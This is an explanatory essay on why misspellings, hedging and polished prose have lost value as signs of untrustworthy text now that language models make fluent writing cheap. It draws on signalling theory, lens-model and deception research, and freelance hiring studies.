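# When spelling errors, odd phrasing and hedging stop marking untrustworthy text

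## What is a surface cue, and when is it evidence?

A surface cue is a feature of a text's wording or form that a reader can notice without checking the content. Examples include misspellings, odd phrasing, clumsy greetings and hedging, which is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may", "appears" or "I think". Readers have long used these cues to guess at things they cannot see, such as the writer's honesty or care. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now produce fluent text at almost no cost, which changes how much readers can learn from these cues.

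Suppose you receive an email in your bank's name. The sender warns you that a stranger has tried to enter your account, asks you to confirm your password through a link, and spells "account" with one c. This could be phishing, which means impersonating a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or access. You could phone the bank to find out, but the misspelling is already visible, and many people would delete the email because of it. Their reasoning is sound only if misspellings are more common in fraudulent mail than in honest mail.

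The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a cue appears in bad texts than in good ones. It is the share of bad texts that contain the cue divided by the share of good texts that contain it. If the ratio is 1, a reader learns nothing from the cue. Cue validity is the broader term for how well a cue predicts the hidden property, and researchers also measure it with correlations and regression weights. Each of these measures describes a particular population of senders at a particular time. For example, a misspelling may be strong evidence of fraud in a bank's email but little evidence of anything in a text from a cousin.

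### Cues and signals

The sender of the bank email chose the logo, the urgent tone and the bank's name to make you believe something, but the misspelling got in by accident. Biologists who study animal communication call a feature a signal if it is there to influence the receiver, and a cue if it informs the receiver without being there for that purpose.

Laidre and Johnstone, in *Animal signals*, give a mouse rustling in the undergrowth as an example of a cue. A predator can locate the mouse by the sound, but the sound is a by-product of foraging and did not evolve to inform anyone. Their example of a signal is a hermit crab raising its claw, a gesture that evolved to convey that the crab may attack. The opponent flees, and both avoid a fight. Cues and signals can look almost identical. Cartmill (2023), in *Using the Senses in Animal Communication*, contrasts a pigeon that limps because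 its leg is injured with birds that perform a broken-wing display to lead predators away from the nest. Cartmill also likens the distinction between signals and cues to the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the expression a person gives, through deliberate use of words and symbols, and the expression a person gives off.

A single act can carry both a signal and a cue. A rattlesnake's rattle probably evolved to warn off predators, which makes it a signal. Stegmann (2013) points out in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication* that the rattle also clicks faster when the snake is warmer, and that California ground squirrels become more vigilant when they hear a warm snake, which is more agile and so more dangerous. The rattle did not evolve to reveal temperature, so the click rate is a cue for the squirrel. Similarly, the message of a phishing email is a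 signal, and the spelling in it is a cue.

These definitions rest on evolution, but people who write emails also learn and plan. The entry on signaling in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, includes learned and deliberate signals, and distinguishes signals from cues by whether they benefit the sender. An injured deer's limp helps the wolf but not the deer, so it is a cue.

Cues can turn into signals. According to Laidre and Johnstone, many threat displays began as the opening movements of a real attack, which opponents had learned to recognize. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, model how traits that receivers first read as cues of quality become extravagant signals. Something similar happens with writing. Once job applicants learn that employers discard letters with errors, they proofread with employers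 in mind, and clean spelling becomes a deliberate signal.

When a signal is reliable, others can gain by faking it. The biologist John Maynard Smith, whose argument Laidre and Johnstone retell, imagined a population in which a threat display reliably meant an attack was coming. A mutant that displays without intending to fight still drives its rivals away, so its descendants spread until every animal displays and the display no longer helps predict an attack. One thing that can prevent this is a costly signal, which burdens fakers more than honest signallers. The misspelling in the bank email, by contrast, stayed informative only as long as the fraudster didn't notice it or didn't know how to fix it.

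### The lens model

Whether a cue is informative is a separate question from whether people rely on it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik built a model around this distinction, starting from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, draw the model as a diagram. The left side shows what a person wants to know but cannot observe, such as tomorrow's weather or, in our case, whether an email is a fraud. The person's judgment is on the right. The cues sit between them, like a lens the person has to look through.

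Each cue has a line on either side. The left line represents its ecological validity, called cue validity above, which is how strongly the cue correlates with the truth. The right line represents cue utilization, which is how strongly the cue correlates with the person's judgment. The correlation between the person's judgment and the truth is called "achievement". In the model, a cue's utilization can differ from its validity.

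Researchers usually treat a judgment as a weighted sum of cues, J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …, where each C is a cue and the β beside it is its weight. They fit the formula once to the truth and once to the person's verdicts, then compare the weights. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond gave an early demonstration in 1955, in which ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors of a Rorschach inkblot test. Their estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test.

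A correlation of that size could reflect poor judges or poor cues, and an equation from the 1960s helps to tell these apart. In its simplified form, achievement is the product of three numbers:

- how well the cues predict the truth
- how well the cues predict the person's judgments
- how closely the two sets of predictions agree

*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) applied the equation to lie detection, where people average 54% correct and guessing would give 50%. From decades of pooled experiments, Hartwig and Bond got 0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93. The first term, how well the cues predict the truth, is low because liars do not behave very differently from honest people, which leaves even a well-calibrated observer little to find. In studies of other kinds of judgment, where the cues predicted the truth at about 0.80, average achievement was 0.56. The last term, agreement,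 is very high, which counts against the usual explanation that people look for the wrong things. Hartwig and Bond inferred it from the other three figures, though, and under less convenient assumptions it falls to somewhere between 0.73 and 0.86.

Hartwig and Bond also found that the cues were on average 2.77 times as strongly related to judgments of lying as to lying itself. Some of this gap would exist even if people didn't overreact, because the cues barely predict lying, and the judgments of anyone who relies mainly on them will correlate with them more strongly than lying does. Individual cues suggest overreaction more strongly. Observers were more likely to judge speakers as liars if they sounded uncertain (a correlation of 0.43), and these speakers were in fact slightly more likely to be lying (0.14). Observers were much less likely to suspect speakers who seemed competent (−0.59),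 although seeming competent was almost unrelated to lying (−0.02). This last figure comes from only three studies with 90 speakers. The evidence concerns speech and behavior, so it applies to written hedges and polished prose only by analogy.

In a small study of email, *Evaluating the applicability of the double system lens model*, Molinaro and Bolton (2018) directly compared how well cues predicted phishing with how much readers relied on them. Ten students sorted 38 messages, 18 of them phishing. Spelling and grammar errors had a weight of just 0.033 in predicting which messages were phishing, against 0.542 for missing details about the signer. Yet three of the students sorted as if errors had a weight between 0.42 and 0.56. These weights are net of the other cues, so an error might be informative on its own and still add little for a reader who has already noticed that nobody signed the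 message. Molinaro and Bolton don't claim that the numbers hold for other mail, and 38 emails are too few to support that claim, but the study does show that individual readers can give errors much more weight than they have in predicting phishing.

Readers learn how much weight to give a surface cue, such as a misspelling, from the mail they have received. If senders change, those weights lag behind. Feedback corrects this only partly, because someone who deletes every misspelled message never finds out which ones were honest.

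The same analysis works when the judge is a machine. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies the lens model to a language model that answers questions about a text, and splits the right-hand side into two steps. The language model first encodes the cues internally, then reads that encoding out into an answer. Researchers can only infer how human judges use cues from their judgments, but they can look for each of these steps separately in a language model. A cue may be present in the encoding without having its proper effect on the answer.

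### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of mail is fraudulent, and that errors appear in 60% of fraudulent messages and 5% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. Before you read a message, the odds that it is fraudulent are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Finding an error multiplies those odds by 12, which gives 12 to 49, a probability of about 20%.

So even with a strong cue, four out of five misspelled messages are honest, because honest mail is so much more common. A message without errors has about a 0.9% chance of being fraudulent, less than half the 2% rate for all messages.

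Now suppose that fraudsters get better at writing, and errors fall to 6% of fraudulent messages while honest senders carry on as before. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.2. In a batch of 10,000 messages, the two situations look like this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Chance of fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Errors in 60% of frauds** | | | |
| Message with errors | 120 | 490 | about 20% |
| Clean message | 80 | 9,310 | about 0.9% |
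| **Errors in 6% of frauds** | | | |
| Message with errors | 12 | 490 | about 2.4% |
| Clean message | 188 | 9,310 | about 2.0% |

I would not start with the fall from 20% to 2.4% if the aim is to keep people safe, though it stands out first.

The larger loss is that readers are falsely reassured by clean prose, which used to cut the risk of fraud by more than half but now barely changes it. About 94% of messages are clean, so a reader who relaxes at good spelling is relaxed nearly all the time. That reader used to let through 80 of the 200 frauds and now lets through 188.

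Clean writing still offers little reassurance if honest senders also clean up their prose. Suppose errors appear in only 1% of honest messages and still in 6% of fraudulent ones. The likelihood ratio rises back to 6, and a misspelled message has about an 11% chance of being fraudulent, which is worth some suspicion. But a clean message still has about a 1.9% chance of being fraudulent, because almost everyone writes cleanly, including fraudulent senders.

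Stegmann does the same kind of calculation for red deer. A stag starts out thinking a rival is equally likely to be weak or strong. Strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak ones 5% of the time, so after frequent roaring the chance that the rival is weak falls from 50% to 6%. Stegmann stresses that the stag can infer nothing from the roar unless it knows those rates. Someone sorting email also needs to know the rates, and the ones they know may be out of date. In the invented example, a reader who still trusts the old figures puts the risk of a clean message at 0.9% when it is really 2.0%.

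### What language models changed

A fraudster working in a second language once had to find a fluent accomplice, copy somebody else's text or put up with mistakes. Language models now give honest and dishonest senders alike fluent text in almost any widely written language, within seconds and at almost no cost. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, discusses a study of an online market for freelancers by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, who warn that AI's ability to "cheaply produce expertly-written text" threatens many markets that rely on written communication that takes effort to produce. Besides job applications and fraud, the problem affects peer review, grading and the rating of AI answers, where people also read prose to judge something other than the prose itself.

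## How much did readers rely on errors and hedging, and were they right to?

### What a misspelling costs the writer

*Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (Witchel, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested how misspellings affect readers' trust in advice about multiple sclerosis. The researchers took nine passages from online forums and websites, cut each to 100 words or fewer, and made versions with no misspellings, two misspellings and five. The errors, such as "pisitive" and "theere", were easy to spot and left the meaning clear. A hundred British adults each read one version of every passage and rated it on a slider from "completely untrustworthy" to "completely trustworthy", scored from 0 to 100. The instructions did not mention spelling.

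Two misspellings lowered trust by 5.9 points on average, and five lowered it by 13.6. Content mattered more, since the most and least trusted passages differed by 28.6 points, just over twice the effect of five misspellings. By the same estimates, five misspellings would lower the most trusted passage's score to about 50, close to the 48 or so that a middling passage scored without misspellings.

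The penalty is about 3.0 points per error for two errors and 2.7 for five, so it grows almost in proportion to the number of errors. A reader who dismissed an author at the first mistake would penalize two misspellings as heavily as five. Witchel and colleagues conclude that readers instead add errors to everything else they weigh. This is probably right, but the average would also fall gradually if each reader had a sharp cutoff and the cutoffs differed, with some giving up on a text after two errors and others only after five.

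The researchers also ran the test on 30 more people and asked them how they had reached their ratings. Nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, and only a fifth mentioned something they already knew about the subject. The researchers had picked an unfamiliar topic because they expected people who couldn't judge the content to rely on the writing. Readers who know the subject may care less about spelling.

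In an earlier study with 301 participants, the same group compared misspellings with words in capitals, which many people read as shouting. *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* (Witchel, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) found that five misspellings lowered trustworthiness ratings by 8.9 points, five capitalized words or phrases lowered them by 6.4, and both together lowered them by 14.3. The combined penalty is close to the sum of the separate ones, so readers marked a text down for capitals even when they had already marked it down for spelling. The penalty for five misspellings was smaller than in the later study, but the margins of error overlap, and about 10 points is a fair estimate for this kind of text.

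The penalty for spelling errors eventually levels off. Witchel and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Martin-Lacroux and Lacroux in which professional recruiters treated five spelling errors on a résumé as about as damaging as having much less relevant work experience, but ten errors did no more harm than five. Recruiters who were weak spellers themselves were more lenient. Job applicants have every reason to proofread, so a recruiter who has already seen five errors may learn little from a sixth.

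### Hedged speech in court

The best-known research on hedging comes from courtrooms. In the 1970s the anthropologist William O'Barr and his colleagues recorded trials in North Carolina and noticed that some witnesses hedged with phrases like "sort of" and "I guess", hesitated, used many intensifiers such as "very", and made statements in a questioning tone. The researchers called this style "powerless". *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting* (Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr, 1978) compared two versions of a witness's testimony that had the same facts but different styles. People who heard or read the powerless version found the witness less credible. The versions differed in several features, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from hedges.

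O'Barr and Atkins (1980), in *"Women's Language" or "Powerless Language"?*, looked at which witnesses spoke this way. In the trial recordings, women with professional standing used few of these features and some men of low status used many, although other scholars had described many of them as typical of women. They concluded that the style reflected a speaker's social position and experience of courtrooms more than their sex. Jurors who discounted hedged testimony were therefore partly judging witnesses by their social position.

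Some hedges report real uncertainty. If a doctor writes that a drug "may cause nausea", "may" is part of the information, because some patients feel sick and others don't. If a junior employee writes "I just sort of wondered if maybe the total is wrong", the hedges are there for politeness, and the total may well be wrong. One way to tell these apart is to look at where the hedges fall. Hedging in every sentence reflects the writer's habit or social position, but when a writer hedges only a couple of claims and states the rest flatly, those claims are the ones to check.

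Listeners can take into account whether a speaker's confidence was justified, if they are able to find out. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people act as jurors and judge witnesses who differed in confidence. At first the jurors found the more confident witness more credible. Once they learned that each witness had got a detail wrong, they preferred the one who had been unsure about that detail. Most readers of a letter or a forum post never learn about such errors, so the more confident writer still seems more credible to them.

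How well people's confidence predicts their accuracy depends on when they express it. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reviews research on witnesses who pick a suspect from a lineup. If the police run the lineup properly, high confidence at that first identification is a good sign of accuracy. Confidence at trial is a much poorer guide, because by then the witness may have heard that other evidence points to the same person. So it would be a mistake to ignore expressions of doubt or to treat a firm tone as evidence in itself.

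### Do errors and hedges give away a lie?

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges, whose average accuracy at telling lies from truths was 54%. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Because they mistook the other 39% of truths for lies, a verdict of "lie" was only 1.2 times as common for lies as for truths. A misspelling had the same likelihood ratio in the invented example once fraudsters had learned to write.

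DePaulo and colleagues (2003) examined 158 possible cues to lying across 120 studies. According to *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026), nearly 75% of them were unrelated to deception, and most of the others were weak. The 2026 paper also found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues rated truthful statements as slightly more credible, but were no better at recognizing lies.

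The evidence on hedging depends on whether researchers measure the impression a speaker makes or count the words. DePaulo and colleagues found that liars came across as somewhat more uncertain than truth-tellers, by 0.30 standard deviations. *Meta-analysis of computer-assessed linguistic cues to deception* pooled 44 datasets in which software had counted features of true and false accounts. Tentative words such as "may", "seem" and "perhaps" were slightly more common in the true accounts, by 0.13 standard deviations, so in a random pair of one true and one false account, the true one would be the more tentative about 54% of the time.

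These findings can both be correct. Liars may sound or look uncertain without choosing more uncertain words. They may also avoid tentative words in order to seem credible, although the meta-analysis reports no direct evidence that they do this on purpose. Other research fits this idea, finding that liars admit to gaps in their memory less often than truth-tellers do. Readers can't hear a writer's voice or see their face, and those who treat tentative words like "perhaps" as a sign of dishonesty are relying on words that liars, if anything, use slightly less often than truth-tellers.

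*Meta-analysis of computer-assessed linguistic cues to deception* found almost no difference in writing errors between lies and truths (0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way). This estimate comes from eight datasets containing 990 accounts, after two outliers were removed. One possible reason is that liars check their writing more carefully. A study that recorded keystrokes found that liars used backspace and delete slightly more often, but it did not examine whether they were correcting typing errors.

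This result doesn't prove that misspellings were useless for spotting fraudulent email. In a typical deception experiment, the liars and truth-tellers come from the same group of people, often students, and the experimenter decides who lies. The experiment can show whether lying makes people write worse, and apparently it doesn't. But someone sorting email needs to know whether the people who send fraudulent email write worse than the people who send honest email. They might, for example if many fraudsters write in a second language and banks employ professional writers. A misspelling would then be evidence about who wrote the message.

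Features of the content distinguish true accounts from false ones better than errors or hedges do. In *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) report that the amount of detail is the best of the frequently studied verbal cues. Truth-tellers give 0.55 standard deviations more detail than liars, so in a random pair of one true and one false account, the true one would be more detailed about 65% of the time.

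Researchers disagree about how far to trust these findings. In simulations, *Lessons From Pinocchio* showed that small studies and publishing only positive results could have inflated the reported effects so much that nobody can tell which are real. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* reports that the more often researchers have studied a cue, the less evidence there is that it works, and that even combinations of cues reach at most about 70% accuracy. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* objects that the skeptics rely on old data. Nearly all the studies in the 2003 survey date from 1970 to 1997, when the field concentrated on nonverbal behavior and lies about emotions, and the survey barely covers the dozens of later studies of verbal content. That objection might support amount of detail as a cue, but it doesn't apply to misspellings, because the null result for writing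 errors comes from studies published since 2002.

### Carelessness and lack of skill

Witchel and colleagues list two reasons researchers give for why errors reduce trust. Errors suggest that the author lacks education or expertise, or that the author hasn't taken enough trouble. Many readers who dislike misspellings, then, aren't looking for lies. A misspelling is also better evidence of either problem than of lying, almost by definition. If it remains in the final version, either the writer didn't know the correct spelling or nobody checked the text properly.

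It is harder to tell whether people who are careless with spelling are careless with anything else. Lending offers a rare chance to check, because lenders eventually find out who pays. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied customers of a German online shop who received their goods before paying. Those who made a typing error in their email address were much more likely to leave the bill unpaid. Some may have entered a wrong address deliberately to avoid reminders, so carelessness is not the only possible explanation.

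*Description-Text Related Soft Information in Peer-to-Peer Lending* (Dorfleitner, Priberny and colleagues, 2016) studied two websites where private individuals lend to strangers. On one of them, spelling errors in the borrower's description helped to predict whether the loan would be funded. Among funded loans, features of the text hardly predicted who would default. This suggests that lenders were reacting to something that didn't matter, but the study can't settle the question because the researchers could not observe whether the many applicants who were turned down would have repaid. Borrowers who got funded despite bad spelling may have had other strengths, such as a steady income, that made up for it.

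Errors are probably some evidence about a writer's care and skill, but how strong that evidence is depends on the setting. A misspelled word in a legal contract, which several people should have read, is more worrying than one in a text message typed on a bus.

### Who paid for the rule

Readers who penalize errors will penalize some honest and careful people. Second-language writers make mistakes in idiom and grammar that native speakers would not, however well they know their subject. Dyslexia makes accurate spelling difficult even for someone who checks every line. Witchel and colleagues point out that typing errors may also be more common among people with multiple sclerosis. On a real forum about the disease, the penalty the researchers measured could therefore fall on patients, who have first-hand experience of it.

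Deleting every misspelled message can affect some honest writers much more than others. In the earlier invented example, a reader who does this loses the 5% of honest messages that contain errors. If 40% of honest messages from second-language writers contain errors, the reader loses 40% of those. For these writers' messages, the likelihood ratio is only 60 divided by 40, or 1.5, so the reader is deleting many of them on very weak evidence.

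Readers are more forgiving of errors when they know a reason for them. Vignovic and Thompson (2010), in *Computer-Mediated Cross-Cultural Collaboration*, asked people to judge the sender of an email. Spelling and grammar errors made the sender seem less able and less trustworthy, but the effect shrank when readers learned that the sender came from another culture. Learning this did not make them more forgiving of senders whose emails were curt and lacked a conversational tone. Readers apparently excuse bad grammar from someone of a foreign background but not seeming rudeness, even though politeness norms also differ between cultures.

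Accents raise a similar problem in speech. In 2010 Lev-Ari and Keysar played trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", to native English speakers, who rated how likely each was to be true. The listeners believed the statements less when the speaker had a foreign accent. They knew the speakers were only reading out sentences that a native speaker had supplied, so Lev-Ari and Keysar ruled out prejudice and argued that people find a statement less believable when it is harder to process. An earlier study by Reber and Schwarz gives this some support, since people judged written statements as truer when the color of the text made them easier to read.

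*Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) reviews later attempts to repeat the accent result, which have been mixed. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found the effect with Polish-accented English, and it shrank after listeners had spent time getting used to the accent, as the processing explanation predicts. Souza and Markman reused the original statements with Brazilian and Korean speakers and found no effect. They also added background noise to make native speech harder to hear, and this did not reduce belief either. Stocker found no effect with several accents in Switzerland.

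Lorenzoni and colleagues then ran their own test with 60 Italian listeners. Half heard native speakers and half heard foreign speakers from 16 countries, so nobody could directly compare the two groups or get used to one accent. Accent made no difference to how true the statements seemed. A separate set of listeners rated the foreign speakers less favorably on social traits, but these ratings were unrelated to how true the statements seemed. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, these studies together give little reason to think that an accent reliably makes people doubt a plain factual statement.

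The evidence of harm is more consistent when people judge the speaker. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* summarizes research in which speakers with standard accents seemed warmer and more competent in job interviews, and more truthful as eyewitnesses, than speakers with foreign accents. A poor opinion of the speaker can also lower people's opinion of what the speaker proposes. In *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict*, native Hebrew speakers listened to a trust-building proposal from a Palestinian delegate. When the delegate had a heavy Arabic accent, listeners thought him less competent and less warm than when he had no detectable accent, and judged the proposal less favorable to them.

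## Why do these cues fail when fluent text becomes cheap?

How a cue fails depends on why it was informative. Misspellings and odd phrasing mostly result from low skill or effort, so they disappear once honest and deceptive writers alike can easily remove them.

Applicants tailor a letter to a particular employer in order to impress. Such a letter can signal ability if able applicants find it easier to write than weak ones do.

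A sender can also choose wording to filter who replies. The researcher Cormac Herley argued that some scammers tell implausible stories on purpose, so that only the most gullible people answer. Making fluent text easy to produce doesn't automatically remove this filter, because these scammers could already have told more plausible stories. It is more likely to undermine by-products and costly signals.

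### When a costly signal works

The economist Michael Spence set out the condition for a costly signal in 1973, using education as his main example, and it applies equally to job application letters. Suppose a good letter takes an able worker 1 unit of time and effort and a weak worker 3, and the job is worth 2 units to either of them. If employers hire people who send good letters, an able worker gains 1 by writing one, and a weak worker would lose 1. Only able workers then write good letters, so employers can identify them even if nothing in the letter bears on the job.

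Now suppose a language model cuts the cost to 0.1 for both able and weak applicants. Everyone writes a good letter, so the employer can't use the letters to tell the two groups apart. This is called pooling. Applicants may still have to send letters, since an employer who expects one could think badly of anyone who doesn't. The economist Judd Kessler told Fortune (2026) that a signal that once took hours to produce now takes seconds or minutes, which makes it what economists call "cheap talk".

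A letter can still be a useful signal at a lower cost if it costs able workers less than weak ones. Suppose the model had cut the cost to 0.5 for able workers and 1.5 for weak ones. Both would write, since both costs are below 2. But if the employer asked for a letter twice as long, the costs would rise to 1 and 3, and only able workers would write. When the costs are equal, no length separates the two groups, because a letter too long to be worth a weak worker's time is also too long for an able one.

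Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models what happens when AI narrows the gap in effort between able and weak workers without closing it. Able workers can sometimes still prove themselves, but they have to produce more, and the extra work can outweigh the effort that AI saves. If standing out takes more effort than it is worth, they settle for the same letter as everyone else. Weak workers then produce that letter with AI while able workers write it by hand, and the employer can't see the difference. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) shows that the hiring rule that suits an employer best can place a large burden on applicants even when their applications no longer improve selection.

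### Dilution, reversal and lag

Suppose half of all applicants are able, and an employer receives a polished letter. The chance that an able applicant sent it depends on how often able and weak applicants send polished letters, as the invented figures below show. Weak applicants correspond to bad texts in this example, so a likelihood ratio below 1 counts in the applicant's favor.

| | Able applicants who send one | Weak applicants who send one | Likelihood ratio | Chance the sender is able |
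| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before language models | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 80% |
| Dilution | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Reversal | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 40% |

Dilution means the cue no longer separates good senders from bad ones. Reversal means polish now predicts lower quality, which can happen if weaker applicants rely on AI more. In Vaccari's model, they have a reason to, because AI saves them more effort. Researchers have measured a reversal in scientific papers, where complex writing predicted lower quality instead of higher among papers written with AI.

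Lag is a mistake by the reader. For example, an employer may still think a polished letter has an 80% chance of coming from an able applicant after the real chance has fallen. To detect lag, researchers need to measure both what employers respond to and how well the people they hire perform.

### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

Job applications are the best-measured case, largely because of Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs such as building a website, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. According to Anaïs Galdin in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them.

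In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure how well proposals were tailored to the job, they had a language model score more than 1.6 million of them 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood how complex the task was. The other four concerned general quality, including relevant experience and clear, mostly grammatical English.

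The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker scored zero on them. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. Galdin and Silbert also had people score a small sample, and the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $25.67 price cut, when prices averaged about $149. When Galdin and Silbert separated the two sets of questions, they found that employers would pay for tailoring but detected no willingness to pay for general quality. Good grammar therefore can't account for much of the $25.67. A worker can paste one well-written proposal into a hundred applications, but has to tailor each one separately.

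Even then, the signal took little effort to produce. Workers applied an average of 1.47 minutes after opening the job post. Yet this brief effort still gave employers some information. The same worker's proposals were more tailored when they took longer, and hired workers who had taken longer were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button, using the job post and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who has used it. By the spring and summer of 2024, much had changed:

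| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.16 | 7.50 overall, 11.88 with the website's tool |
| Price cut with the same effect as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Proposals that took longer | Scored higher | Scored higher without the tool, lower with it |
| Higher score predicts a five-star job | Yes | No detectable link |

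The proposals' scores were more spread out than before, and employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one. But tailoring had been diluted as a signal, because it no longer helped employers predict who would do the job well.

The table also shows a partial reversal in the link between tailoring and time, since workers who spent longer on AI-written proposals got lower scores. But Galdin and Silbert did not find that workers with higher scores did worse work.

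The figures also suggest that employers were slow to adjust. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of a five-star job. In 2024 the estimate was about zero, with a margin of error of half a percentage point, yet employers still favored tailored proposals by $14.85. Some may simply have liked to see interest in their project. The ratings also cover only people who got hired, and a worker hired despite a generic proposal probably had something else to recommend them.

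### What if proposals carried no information?

Galdin and Silbert also estimated how losing the signal would change who gets hired. They couldn't observe ability directly, so they built a model in the style of Spence, in which able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They fitted it to the market before ChatGPT and inferred each worker's ability from their price and effort. Then they simulated the same market with proposals that took no effort to write and gave employers no information, so employers had to choose by price and visible characteristics such as country and reputation.

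In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

The result is an estimate of what would happen if proposals lost all their value as signals and nothing else changed. Nobody has observed that shift in real hiring. In the actual data, tailoring still influenced employers somewhat in 2024. Employers can also add interviews or tests, and AI may change how well people do the work. Galdin and Silbert left these changes out to isolate the effect of losing the signal.

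The size of the effect depends on how workers' ability relates to their costs. In this market, able workers tend to have higher costs, for example because their time is worth more, so they find it harder to compete on price. Once employers can't tell who is able, weaker workers with lower costs win more of the jobs. If able workers had lower costs, price competition would have selected many of them anyway.

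Employers are about as well off as before, because the work is weaker but they pay about 5% less for it. Workers as a group lose about 4% of what they gained from the market, even though they no longer put any effort into proposals.

The simulation also assumes that employers have little information about workers besides their proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. But in their raw data, workers with better reputations were clearly more likely to earn five stars, so an employer who relied on reputation instead of proposals would still have some information about who was likely to do well.

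### How employers responded to the AI tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website over eight months in 2023, before and after the tool arrived. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. They measured tailoring more simply, by how much the distinctive words in a letter overlapped with those in the job post.

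Letters written with the tool were 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. Workers whose earlier letters had been generic gained most from access. Those whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained less than half as much as the average worker, so the tool narrowed the gap that had made the letters informative.

Employers reacted quickly after the tool arrived. The link between a tailored letter and a callback (here, an invitation to chat) fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. When choosing whom to contact, employers gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score, which is based on past jobs and reviews. The 52% drop reflects how employers treated letters, so it doesn't by itself measure how much less the letters revealed about ability.

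The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for workers who did not use the tool. It fell by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but those who still wrote careful letters themselves got less credit for it because employers could not reliably tell that they had.

The drop appeared within the first month. It was 51% among employers who had hired on the site shortly before the tool arrived and 28.5% among those who hadn't. Few employers hire often enough to learn from their own mistakes, so Cui and colleagues suggest that the experienced ones noticed sooner that the applications had changed. People who rarely read applications may take the longest to adjust.

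It is less clear whether the tool helped the workers who had it. Cui and colleagues first reported that access raised callbacks. In their revised study, the increase is 5.2%, but reasonable doubts about whether the two groups of workers were comparable undermine that result, and the researchers now call it only suggestive.

They found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages. The hiring result is consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the hiring rate also barely moved and the main change was in who got the jobs. The simulation also predicted a fall in wages, which the study did not find, but workers had used the tool for only 17% of letters, and the study ended five months after the tool's launch.

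### Better letters without more interviews

Letters on Freelancer.com are short, and the jobs often last a few hours or days. *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2026) tested longer letters for permanent jobs. The researchers recruited 137 students who were about to graduate from Tilburg and Utrecht universities and gave each an hour to write to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. They let some students use ChatGPT and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the company then graded each application without knowing about the experiment.

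The letters written with access to ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, although the difference was barely statistically significant even at a lenient threshold. The weakest letters improved most. Errors fell by more than a third, from about 12 per letter, but the students used longer words, their letters were harder to read, and recruiters did not rate them as clearer.

Recruiters were not detectably more willing to interview these applicants. Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain that ChatGPT mainly improved the opening and closing of the letter, while recruiters' interest in an interview correlated with the clarity of the letter and the section on the applicant's motivation. That is plausible, but 137 students are too few to show that ChatGPT made no difference. Given the margin of error, its effect could be anything from lowering the odds of a better interview rating by about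 a quarter to more than doubling them.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters hired online each graded five of the letters. The researchers told some recruiters that ChatGPT had helped with certain letters and asked them to say which. This group was right 49% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers told other recruiters which letters ChatGPT had helped with. These recruiters did not mark those letters down, but they gave higher grades to the best letters written without ChatGPT. That last finding rests on only four letters in the top third of the sample, two of each kind.

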